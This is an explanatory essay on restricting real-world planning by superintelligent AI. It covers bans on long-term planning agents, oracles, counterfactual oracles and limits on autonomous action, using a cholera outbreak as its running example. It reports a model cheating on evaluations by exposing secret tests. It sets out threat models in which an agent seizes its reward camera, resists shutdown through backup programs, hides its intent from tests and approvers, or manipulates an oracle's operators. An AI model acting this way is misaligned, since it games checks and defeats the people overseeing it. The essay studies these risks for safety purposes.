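# Real-World Planning by Superintelligent AI: Forbidding It, Limiting Its Goals, and Keeping the Limits

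## What it means to let a superintelligent system plan, and how that can be restricted

In artificial intelligence (AI), real-world planning means choosing a sequence of actions because of their predicted effects on the world outside the computer. Software that schedules delivery vans does a little of this. A superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could do much more of it, with far larger effects, good or bad. Some people would therefore never let such a system plan, while others would let it plan only for limited goals.

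Nobody has built a superintelligence, and definitions differ in how capable a system must be to count as one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. Even a system that did qualify would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

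### What a planner consists of

A planner needs a model that predicts consequences, a goal that ranks them, and a search over possible actions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the simplest case: people supply a cost function and a description of the goal, and the system finds the cheapest sequence of actions that gets there. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the usual method scores each plan by an average:

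value of a plan = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the goal's scores for what happens at each step. E is the average over the futures the model predicts, weighted by their probability. The system searches for the plan with the highest value.

The remaining symbol, γ, is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It strongly influences the system's horizon, which is how far into the future the system considers consequences when it chooses. With γ at 0.95 per year, an outcome ten years away counts for about 60% of the same outcome today. With γ at 0.5, it counts for about a thousandth. A designer can also cut the sum off at a fixed date. A long-term planning agent, at the other extreme, is a system designed to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time.

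The three parts need not be separate pieces of software. In reinforcement learning, a system is trained to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward, and the result can be a direct rule from situations to actions. Such a system can behave like a planner even if nobody wrote a search routine into it, because training favoured actions that lead to high reward. This complicates a ban on planning, since an inspector may find no search module and would have to establish whether the system's choices depend on their consequences.

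Prediction and answering factual questions both involve less than planning. A weather model can forecast sunshine, but it has no goal of producing it and no means to do so. A system that answers factual questions can report which wells contain bacteria, and a person then decides what to do about them. The distinction is less clear when the person asks "what should we do?", because a good answer is a plan that only needs to be carried out.

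A chess program has all three parts and may search intensively, but the rules of the game supply a complete model and a complete goal, and its moves change only the board. A search for a mathematical proof is closed in the same way, since each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not. Outside such settings, Russell argues, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly, and omissions matter more as machines become more capable. When a planner has access to a city's water supply, a badly specified goal endangers the public instead of just losing a game.

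### How long a task agents can now complete

In Russell's textbook, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat. The term is now commonly used more narrowly for an AI system that takes actions itself in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put that length at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier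 AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had.

These figures come mostly from software and AI research, and they somewhat overstate what the systems can do. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models are still weaker at work that requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can complete are far shorter in real work than on METR's benchmark.

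METR's "time horizon" describes how hard a task is. It is easily confused with a planner's horizon, which is how far ahead the planner gives weight to outcomes. An agent could finish a ten-hour programming job while giving no weight to what happens next week.

### A cholera outbreak under four policies

Suppose cholera breaks out in a large city and the health authority has access to a superintelligent system. Cholera spreads mainly through water and food contaminated with faeces, and it kills by dehydration. People already know how to chlorinate water, rehydrate patients, vaccinate and mend sewers. The hard part is planning which wells, trucks and neighbourhoods come first, with bad data and little time.

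Non-use is the policy of never letting a superintelligent system plan in the real world. The authority may neither give the system control nor ask it for a plan, so officials do the planning. They may use tool AI, which assists people but leaves the decisions and actions to them. An example is a program that forecasts cases by district. The policy might still let the superintelligent system work on a closed problem, such as finding a molecule that binds the cholera toxin. The city avoids the risk of a plan that no human can fully check, but human planners also make mistakes, so the response is still not safe. The city also loses whatever time a better plan would have saved, and some patients die in that time.

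The authority could use the system as an oracle, which only answers questions. Officials ask which of four hundred wells is the most likely source, get an answer in a minute and send a crew. They gain most of the system's knowledge and still make the decisions. But the answer may be wrong in a way nobody at the authority could detect. Another danger is that officials get into the habit of asking every hour what to do next and doing it. They would then be carrying out the system's plan, and their formal right to refuse would mean little.

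A third authority lets the system act on a limited goal, which is to cut new infections inside the city boundary for ninety days, within a fixed budget, and then stop. The system dispatches trucks, adjusts chlorine doses and moves nurses overnight to a new cluster of cases, much faster than any committee could. But the goal doesn't count infections after day ninety or outside the city. A plan that flushes dirty water towards the town downstream therefore scores well, as does one that hands out antibiotics so freely that a resistant strain appears in the fourth month. The authority can forbid both plans, but only if somebody thinks of them beforehand.

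With unrestricted planning, the goal is to end cholera in the city and keep it from coming back. Only this version addresses the whole problem. Over fifteen years, the system might eliminate the disease by raising money for new sewers, replacing the mains and training the engineers. But a goal with no end date also gives the system a reason to control the water budget, influence who becomes mayor, and stay switched on, since it cannot prevent the next outbreak while off. Russell stresses that a highly competent system with an imperfectly stated objective is enough to produce these incentives, even if the machine never develops wishes of its own.

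Russell's own remedy is to build systems that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour, including their commands and objections. He reports that, under certain assumptions, such a system has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. In the cholera example, it would presumably ask before diverting a river. He also lists serious open problems, including that people act irrationally and that their preferences change, perhaps under the machine's influence.

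### Restrictions, and who keeps them

A limit on AI can mean several different things. A capability restriction limits how capable a system may be, or forbids anyone to build it at all. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay that advocates such a limit, proposes prohibiting systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high capability. It would permit systems with one or two of these properties, with more care for those with two. A goal restriction limits what a system is made to pursue: how far ahead, over what part of the world, or how hard. The ninety-day order to the cholera system is a goal restriction, and it doesn't change the system's capabilities.

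Non-use is possible whether or not a superintelligence exists. It takes no effort if a capability restriction holds and none exists. If one is already running in a data centre, non-use depends on people keeping a promise not to use it, and every outbreak gives them a reason to break that promise.

The restrictions also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Keep The Future Human mentions caps on computing power, which an inspector could in principle verify by counting chips. A goal is harder to inspect because the written instruction may specify ninety days while training has shaped the system to pursue something else. For autonomous systems, Keep The Future Human calls for a guarantee in the engineering sense, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. It acknowledges that formal proofs of this kind now work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

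A restriction can be well designed and still not be kept. The developer could build in the ninety-day limit and later retrain the system without it, or the health authority could enter the limit and later change the date. A national law or a treaty between several states could require the limit, but a parliament can repeal the law and a state can leave the treaty.

A limit can end by its keeper's choice, by accident or under competitive pressure. In the cholera city, the authority may well extend the system's mandate on day eighty-five because cases are still falling, and both that extension and the next will be sensible. A contractor might connect the system to the regional water network by mistake. Or a competitor might sell the neighbouring city an unrestricted system that ends its outbreak in half the time, leading the mayor to ask why the restricted one is slower. These failures need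 different remedies, such as careful engineering to prevent the contractor's mistake and a treaty to restrain the competitor.

The system itself can also get round the limit, as present models do on a small scale. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose one task's secret tests, and in another task had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, which if anything makes the unflattering finding more credible. The tests show a system crossing a stated limit where doing so raises its score. They are not evidence of long-term goals, and cheating on a programming test is very different from resisting a health authority.

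### Two claims to test

A common claim is that not using superintelligence is safer but gives up much of its value. Russell estimates that if general-purpose AI raised everyone to a respectable living standard by rich-country measures, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the gain is worth $13.5 quadrillion today, or $6.8 quadrillion if it arrives gradually over twenty years, so delay alone is expensive. His estimate covers general-purpose AI as a whole and doesn't separate out the gain that depends on letting machines plan. Keep The Future Human holds that people who forgo superintelligence and use tools may lose "surprisingly little", and that they can always build it later, once it is safe. It does admit that slower cures are a real loss, and for a patient in the cholera city they would come too late.

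The other claim is that people would not keep either restriction, on capability or on goals, for long. Russell is pessimistic about enforcement and compares the problem to malware, which nobody has managed to suppress. He also describes a less visible failure, in which designers keep making systems a little more helpful than they should be. Designers have a financial incentive to do this, because customers will often pay more for finished work than for advice. However, Russell expects economic incentives to favour strict standards early on, because one bad failure can damage a whole industry.

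If not using superintelligent AI for real-world planning gives up very little, the policy should be fairly easy to keep, and the case for pessimism about enforcement is much weaker. But if it gives up a great deal, there will be strong pressure to abandon the policy for as long as it lasts, and the safety advantage may last only as long as the policy does.

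## The 2024 proposal to prohibit capable long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* in April 2024, is the clearest published case for non-use. It proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Michael Cohen, the lead author, was a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. His co-authors were Noam Kolt, Gillian Hadfield, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning.

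The prohibition would apply before anyone builds the system. Preventing its use doesn't strictly require this, since the owner of a finished planner could leave it switched off. But the authors argue that once the planner was running, it would have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off.

### What the rule covers

The definition, as the host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast read it to Cohen in a 2024 interview, covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". This would include a program that only hands its plans to officials and takes no action itself, if it chose the plans for their long-term results. The definition doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. Fifteen years would be long enough, but it is unclear whether ninety days of cholera control would be.

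The proposal would prohibit a long-term planning agent only if it is also capable enough, which Cohen explains as being able to escape human control and take over infrastructure. A program that schedules sewer replacement over thirty years is a long-term planner, but it couldn't resist an official who wanted to delete it, so it would stay legal. Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, however well they do it, because he doesn't expect an imitator to use its ability for radically superhuman ends.

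He says some capable long-term planners would be "magnificent", but nobody knows how to build those and avoid harmful ones. He would relax the rule if researchers found out how.

### Why an advanced agent would take control of its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes the danger that the 2024 proposal addresses. It analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. The main example is a reinforcement learner.

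Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. Nobody knows how to make such a box, but the authors assume one to show that a problem remains even then. The number still has to reach the computer, so somebody points a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent must learn from experience how its actions change that reward, since nobody can give it a complete model of the world.

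Two explanations fit all of the agent's experience so far. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the first explanation the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the camera is nearer to the agent's computation. The two numbers agree as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so past rewards can't favour either model.

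The rest of the argument needs six assumptions. Cohen restated them in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
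3. It probably has no large built-in bias towards the distal model that would make it dismiss the proximal one.
4. An experiment to tell the two models apart is possible, and cheap according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument could rule an achievement out, it is probably possible for an agent with a wide enough range of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than perfect opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

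In the example, the agent thinks of both models (assumption 1) and takes both seriously (assumption 3). It tests them because the answer affects all its later rewards and it loses almost nothing by testing (assumptions 2 and 4). It puts a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 0.9, which refutes the distal model. From then on, it chooses actions for their effect on what the camera records.

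An agent that held up a sheet with a 1 on it would get the maximum reward for a day or so, until the operators noticed and switched it off. To do well over a long period, it would have to prevent that. Whether doing so is worthwhile depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work yields an average reward of 0.8 a day, while taking lasting control of the camera means thirty days without reward and then 1 a day. Over H days, honest work yields 0.8H and taking control yields H − 30, so taking control is better only if H is more than 150. If the attempt succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a shutdown with no reward, H must be more than 270. If it succeeds eight times in ten or less, honest work is better however large H is. Taking control is therefore better only for an agent that is both far-sighted and capable, the two conditions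 in the *Science* proposal.

After taking control, the agent would keep working to protect its reward. Cohen points out that lowering the chance of ever losing that reward from one in a million to one in ten million raises the agent's expected reward, and nothing in its program penalizes energy use. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the authors' short 2022 account in The Conversation, describes an agent that builds a fortress around its camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. It would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. If assumptions 5 and 6 hold, it would win, and people would have no energy left to live on.

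An off-switch might not be enough, because the agent could start a second program that keeps securing the camera after the first is turned off. Cohen argues that a good plan would include some such precaution, since a plan that fails when someone turns off the agent is weak.

### Which assumption each objection denies

The paper's conclusion holds only for agents that satisfy its assumptions, and Cohen says the paper makes no claim about which agents people are likely to build. Most critics accept that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but dispute one of them.

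The sharpest dispute is about assumption 1. Some AI safety researchers argue that a capable agent may never form hypotheses about the source of its reward, because it may not be trying to get reward. A system trained on chess, for example, could just be trying to win at chess. In his essay, Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must find out in the first few rounds what brings reward in that game, and then do it. He concludes that a system that succeeds in many different environments must be able to pursue reward deliberately, and that it would discover the same strategy works elsewhere.

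That seems right about the ability, but less certain about the goal. In a comment on *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a reader compared the agent to a monk who realises that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation. The monk may still refuse them because he knows they would change what he cares about. With assumption 1 granted, the objection is to a premise that the paper builds into its idealised agent but doesn't list: that the agent's only goals are those it learns from reward.

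Cohen argues that most people don't chase reward at all costs because evolution built many goals directly into the brain, so people are not pure reinforcement learners. Sexual attraction, for instance, comes before any experience that could reward it. This explanation is plausible, but it may also weaken his case about language models, because they too learn much of their behaviour before receiving any reward, by imitating human text.

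Cohen has designed an agent that breaks assumption 2. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the world and judges each action by the worst case among them, so it will pass up an informative experiment if one plausible hypothesis predicts disaster. The quantilizer also breaks this assumption. It looks for a high-scoring action among those a human might plausibly take, instead of the highest-scoring action overall. Cohen finds quantilizers promising but worries that their maximum capability may be low.

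A chess program probably breaks assumption 3, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell that records the result. The same may hold for AlphaFold and other systems with small, closed problems. Cohen replies that most economically valuable work takes place in the real world, where an agent has to model cameras and computers anyway. An interviewer at Hear This Idea suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the "doesn't count" button. He would still like someone to study whether enough such tricks could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

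Assumption 4 becomes doubtful when the agent has a short horizon. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would lose a large share of them by running even a brief experiment, and would have little time to use the answer. Agents that stop learning after training can't run the experiment, but Cohen expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

Many practical safeguards are meant to make assumption 5 false. Developers might shield the wires, have a person approve every action, or set weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Cohen doubts that any of these would work. A person who approves actions can stop only those that look suspicious, and an agent that meant to take control would have to avoid looking suspicious anyway. He thinks supervision by other reinforcement learners fails because one powerful agent could set all its overseers' rewards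 to the maximum, and the overseers would only need to do nothing. He accepts that assumption 5 could fail if the agent were sealed in a room with its operator and cared only about reward it received before the door opened.

Few critics directly dispute assumption 6, which amounts to the claim that an agent could become able to outwit people in a contest over resources. Cohen does not claim this about an agent that is only as clever as Einstein, and he does not predict when it might happen.

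*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021), by Everitt and colleagues, describes design principles that together can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Cohen objects that the paper's solution for tampering with the inputs to a reward function requires a known environment, which in practice means that the designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

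Cohen's essay estimates a 10% chance that, without anyone trying to break the assumptions, at least one will fail in every dangerously advanced agent that careless or unconvinced developers run. He calls his figures deliberately optimistic. They are one researcher's judgement, and someone who finds the monk example persuasive would choose a much higher number.

### Why passing a test proves little

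Cohen, Kolt and colleagues think that a regulator who tests each agent and forbids only the dangerous ones would be unlikely to uncover the danger in a sufficiently capable agent. To learn whether an agent would escape if it could, testers have to give it a real or fake opportunity. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it and cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. If it is fake, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well, because good behaviour leads to deployment.

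Cohen expects fake opportunities to work for a while. He told the Center for AI Policy that researchers could publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the method catches the most advanced agents of the day, and they would still learn nothing about the first agent that sees through it. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a fixed date, when it will already be in use, or misbehave only when its supervisors aren't looking.

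A good result on a perfectly convincing test would be genuine for the agent tested, but it would be no guide to a more capable successor. In the camera arithmetic above, an agent that expects a takeover to fail two times in ten does honest work because the takeover isn't worth the risk. A more capable agent with the same goal might find that a takeover is worth it.

The dilemma applies to a system that passes its tests. Failed tests are still useful, because some systems still misbehave where people can see it. METR, for example, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in tests.

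Alternatively, if researchers could read the agent's predictions, they might see that it expected a certain plan to give it great power, and shut it down before it acted. In his essay, Cohen considers a version in which such predictions set off an alarm and the agent learns to avoid plans that trigger it. The alarm then becomes another obstacle that the agent benefits from getting around, and Cohen thinks a perfect alarm is almost as unlikely as a perfect reward system.

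### Reporting, controls on resources, and false positives

Without reliable tests, regulators need other signs that a system is dangerous. Cohen would have them list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and take over infrastructure, and then estimate what resources and training could produce those capabilities. The *Science* article, as Osogami quotes it, would count a system as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources that it could have those capabilities, so regulators wouldn't have to prove that it does.

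The obvious resource to measure is the computing power used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. Cohen calls this measure crude and guesses that a safe level is somewhere between 10 to the "20 something" and 10 to the "30 something" operations. A limit of 10³⁰ would be a hundred thousand times the threshold of 10²⁵ that the European Union's AI Act uses for a different purpose.

In the abstract of the *Science* article, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues also mention mandatory reporting and controls on production as ways to prevent unlawful development. To address development in other countries, Cohen says in the interview with the Center for AI Policy, a government could restrict another country's access to the necessary hardware, or sign a treaty under which both adopt similar rules and verify each other's compliance. As smaller first steps, he suggests export controls and more openness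 about companies' safety tests.

The host asked how to avoid blocking systems that would help people. Cohen answered that there will "absolutely" be false positives. Better research could reduce them, but he is not optimistic about drawing a very tight boundary, and he thinks governments can't safely wait for one. For the cholera city, this could mean banning a planner that would have replaced the sewers over fifteen years and never harmed anyone. Cohen accepts that loss because nobody can yet tell this planner from one that would take control of the water supply.

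He also doubts that such laws would hold. In his essay, he puts the chance of passing a suitable law at 90% for the European Union, 75% for China and 60% for the United States. The chance that every wealthy, livable jurisdiction would have one is only 30%, because one exception would be enough to attract a determined developer. He gives governments a 20% chance of actually stopping such agents, including any they might build themselves. He means all of these estimates to err on the hopeful side. If he is roughly right, enforcement is the proposal's main weakness, even if every step of the camera argument is correct.

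### Osogami's alternative: limit the number of unsupervised steps

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, agrees that long-term planning agents could be an existential danger and calls the argument for never developing them compelling. But he disagrees about what to measure. Much of the reasoning ability of recent agents comes from computation during use, such as searching through many possible sequences of steps before choosing one, and a limit on training computation would not cover that computation.

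Limiting computation during use is also difficult. Osogami notes that researchers know much less about how this computation affects ability. Several people may run the same agent in parallel, and one run may store results that another picks up later, so it isn't clear where a single run begins and ends. An agent may also find a good solution through a long search and then retrain itself to produce it in one step, using very little computation.

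He would therefore limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. A developer would submit to a regulator a description of the actions the agent may take by itself, the proposed limit, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. The regulator may raise the limit to T actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. At the cholera authority, an order to send out a truck or change a chlorine dose could count as an action, while the system's internal reasoning would not. If the limit were fifty, an official would have to take part after the fiftieth order.

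Osogami would count the connected actions of several agents together, to stop them from dividing a long plan among themselves. He admits he has no solution for agents that happen to work towards the same result without communicating.

An inspector could check such a limit from a log without knowing the system's goal or observing the state of the whole world, which is an advantage over a rule that depends on the goal. The step from T − 1 to T is harder to defend because it assumes that risk grows gradually with sequence length, whereas an agent with a long plan has good reason to look harmless in every short sequence that regulators study. The testing dilemma applies here too, as does Cohen's doubt about human approval, since the official who reviews the fiftieth order sees only orders that look reasonable.

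A single action can also have far-reaching effects, as when an agent starts another program. Osogami responds that developers must exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, and that an agent isn't ready for use if its possible actions are too open-ended to check. This rule would exclude many agents that write and run their own code, which is among the most useful things agents now do.

The autonomy limit seems better suited to preventing accidents than to containing an agent that is trying to get around it. It could slow a chain of errors at the water authority and give someone time to notice. Osogami presents it as a baseline for further research and would keep training computation as one part of a wider set of rules. The two proposals could work together, since his applies mainly to agents that developers want to deploy, and the *Science* rule would keep the most dangerous ones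 from being built.

### The agents of 2026, and the law

The rule is meant to become law, but its definition doesn't make clear enough whether it covers today's agents. In 2024, Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that chatbots trained on human ratings were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and that their abilities came from imitating human text. He called them an "unholy hybrid". Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models on longer, multi-step tasks, which moves them closer to the kind of system he worries about.

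The first half of the definition now fits fairly well, because a developer who rewards a system for finishing a programming job is training it to choose steps that serve a given goal. The words "over a long time horizon" fit less well. If the reward comes when the job ends, after some hours, training gives the system no direct reason to prefer one state of the world next month to another. METR's time horizons don't show whether those words fit, because they measure only how hard a job is. In 2025, Osogami still treated long-term planning agents as something the trend could eventually produce.

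How a developer combines imitation with reward also matters. Cohen's essay distinguishes a system that training keeps close to human-like behaviour from one that starts as a language model and is then trained for reward without that constraint. He sees the first as a possible path to safety, though with hurdles, and the second as only a way to make reinforcement learners more powerful. The two kinds of system could look alike to a customer, so an inspector would need to know how each product was trained.

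A customer who tells an agent to keep a shop profitable for a year, and lets it run, has arguably built a long-term planning agent from a model that wasn't one. But the *Science* rule is addressed to developers, and it defines these agents by what the algorithm was designed to do. On balance, the agents of 2026 are borderline cases under that definition, and the prohibition would cover them only if regulators also judged them capable enough, or set the threshold for computing power low enough to include them.

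None of the laws and bills that Cohen and Osogami discuss contains the proposed prohibition. According to Osogami, the European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then do things such as supply technical documentation, but may still build the model, however far ahead it plans. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also relied on training computation, and President Trump later repealed it. California's bill SB 1047 dealt with AI that causes mass casualties or half a billion dollars in damage. Cohen said it was not really about loss of control at all, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Cohen thought a law strong enough to solve the problem might first need more careful academic debate.

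## Systems that answer questions but do not act

A ban on long-term planning agents would still allow an oracle, a system that only answers questions. If an oracle could give people most of what a superintelligence knows, they would lose much less by forgoing such agents. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford examined oracles and thought they would be safer than machines that act, but still dangerous.

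### The case for an oracle, and the weakness of its operators

A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a computer in a sealed box, with no limbs or motors, that exchanges only text with people. A good box would prevent any escape that requires machinery, so the AI could get out only by persuading or tricking someone.

The paper also argues that people with opposed politics could agree on what a safe oracle is. If libertarians, communists and environmentalists each built an autonomous AI they considered safe, each group would have to give it most of their own values, and the other groups would object to it. But all of them would accept an oracle that stays in its box and answers accurately. Those two requirements are much easier to describe than a whole set of human values, so the paper estimates that a safe autonomous AI is "many orders of magnitude"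 harder to build than a safe oracle.

That estimate is loose, since a short description can still be hard to implement. To make "stay in the box" a rule, for example, programmers would have to define what counts as the oracle, including copies of its code, slightly altered copies, and separate programs that together behave as it does.

The operators are the main weakness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, played a boxed AI against people who would receive $10 if they didn't let him out. He persuaded them to release him in three of five games. Five informal games are weak evidence, but Yudkowsky had only human intelligence. A superintelligent oracle would have much more to offer. It could promise an operator to end a disease, exploit a rivalry between two departments, or hand over a brilliant design with a flaw that nobody could detect.

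People can come to depend on an oracle without being tricked. It may become so important to an economy that nobody dares to switch it off, whatever it does. Suppose the cholera authority gets accurate answers for five years and so lets its epidemiologists go. It could then no longer check the oracle's answers or manage without them.

Operators can slow manipulation. They could restrict the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which leaves little room for eloquence, though a long series of these answers could still push people in a chosen direction. They could reset the oracle after each question to prevent some kinds of long-term plan. They could also put the same question to several differently built oracles that can't communicate, so that a false answer goes undetected only if they all give it.

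Operators can also check a random sample of answers, choosing the sample after the oracle has answered so that it can't treat test questions differently. If a thousand checked answers are all correct, the operators can be fairly confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 of the others are wrong. That is reassuring for routine questions, but an oracle that gave one false answer in ten thousand, on the question that mattered most, would pass the same check about nine times in ten. The method also works only for questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time.

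The paper expects the largest gains from work on the oracle's motivation, meaning what its designers make it pursue.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Accuracy looks like a harmless thing for an oracle to pursue. But a forecast that people read can change what happens, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy does well if it picks a forecast that makes itself come true. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, which he developed further with Xavier O'Rorke, removes this incentive by scoring only forecasts that have had no readers. For a forecast of next week's cholera cases, it works as follows:

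1. The oracle produces a forecast, *a*, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random device that the oracle can't influence decides whether to hide the forecast. It does so with a small probability, ε.
3. If the device hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. A week later an automatic system compares it with the true number of cases, *x*, and gives the oracle a score.
4. If the device doesn't hide the forecast, officials read it and use it, and the oracle's score is zero whatever happens.

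In symbols, the reward is

R = 1_E · S(a, x)

where E is the event that the forecast stays hidden, and 1_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. S is a rule that gives the best expected score to an honest forecast, such as S = −(a − x)². The oracle's expected reward is therefore ε times the average of S over the cases in which nobody reads the forecast. What readers would do doesn't enter into it.

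Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city will have 1,000 new cases next week if nobody sees a forecast. A forecast of 1,000 would alarm officials, who would chlorinate more wells and bring the number down to 400. A forecast of 400 would make them relax, and 900 people would fall ill. A forecast of 700 would produce just enough effort for 700 cases. A forecast of 5,000 would start a panic in which people fled to crowded camps with dirty water, and 5,000 would catch the disease. With ε at 0.01, the scores are:

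| Forecast | Cases if officials read it | Score of an ordinary oracle | Cases if nobody reads it | Expected score of a counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 900 | −250,000 | 1,000 | −3,600 |
| 700 | 700 | 0 | 1,000 | −900 |
| 1,000 | 400 | −360,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | −160,000 |

An ordinary oracle scores equally well by forecasting 700 or 5,000, so it has no incentive to avoid causing the panic. If the panic made case numbers slightly easier to predict, the oracle would score higher by causing it. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 1,000. In most weeks officials read that forecast and act on it, and there are only 400 cases. The forecast is then wrong, but very useful as a warning.

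The method suits only questions whose answers a machine can check later without anyone having read the oracle's reply, which excludes a request to design a better sewer. Scores are also rare. An oracle that answers one question a week with ε at 0.01 gets a score about once every two years, so its developers would have to hide far more of its answers while it was learning.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides the answer only in an imagined world. The oracle is an agent whose few possible actions each display some text on a screen. It learns how the real world works, but it chooses its text by planning in a model where people always see a blank screen. In that model, its reward measures how well the text matches what happens next. Officials never have to go without a forecast, but they rely on the oracle's model of how people behave in front of a blank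 screen.

A second oracle causes problems for either version. If officials who see a blank screen routinely ask another oracle, they read a forecast even when the first oracle's is hidden. Suppose the second oracle would forecast 5,000, and that forecast would start the panic. The first oracle's best answer is then also 5,000, and officials who read it can't tell that it describes the effects of the second oracle's forecast.

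The designers of a counterfactual oracle would also have to limit its goal to its score on the current question. Genewein and colleagues point out that even an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction error has an incentive to control the future and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. A counterfactual oracle whose goal was a high total score over ten years could use an answer that officials read today to make a later hidden week easier to forecast. The designers would also need the oracle to pursue the score as they define it, and not the number the computer records, which is the difficulty in Cohen's camera example.

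### A predictor without goals

The counterfactual oracle still pursues a reward, and its safety depends on the details of that reward. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio and others instead proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned part of that idea into a mathematical argument. Michael Cohen, the lead author of the 2024 proposal for a ban, is a co-author.

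Earlier work on oracles was mostly about how to contain a superintelligence that already had goals. Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop goals. They see two sources of unintended goals in today's language models. Models learn to imitate human text and may pick up human drives in the process. Developers then reward models for answers that please human raters, which favours answers chosen for their effect on people.

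The central component of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Training pushes that number towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting from broad prior beliefs and updating them correctly on all the training data. The Predictor can be wrong if the data are poor, but its designers call it honest in the sense that nobody's preferences about the effects of an answer influence the answer.

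A first program rewrites the training data to reduce imitation. It marks each record as either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or something that someone communicated. A web page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. The Predictor must then estimate separately whether the claim is true, because whether a claim is true helps to explain why people make it. A sentence in which someone expresses a wish for power becomes evidence about that person rather than text for the Predictor to continue in the same voice.

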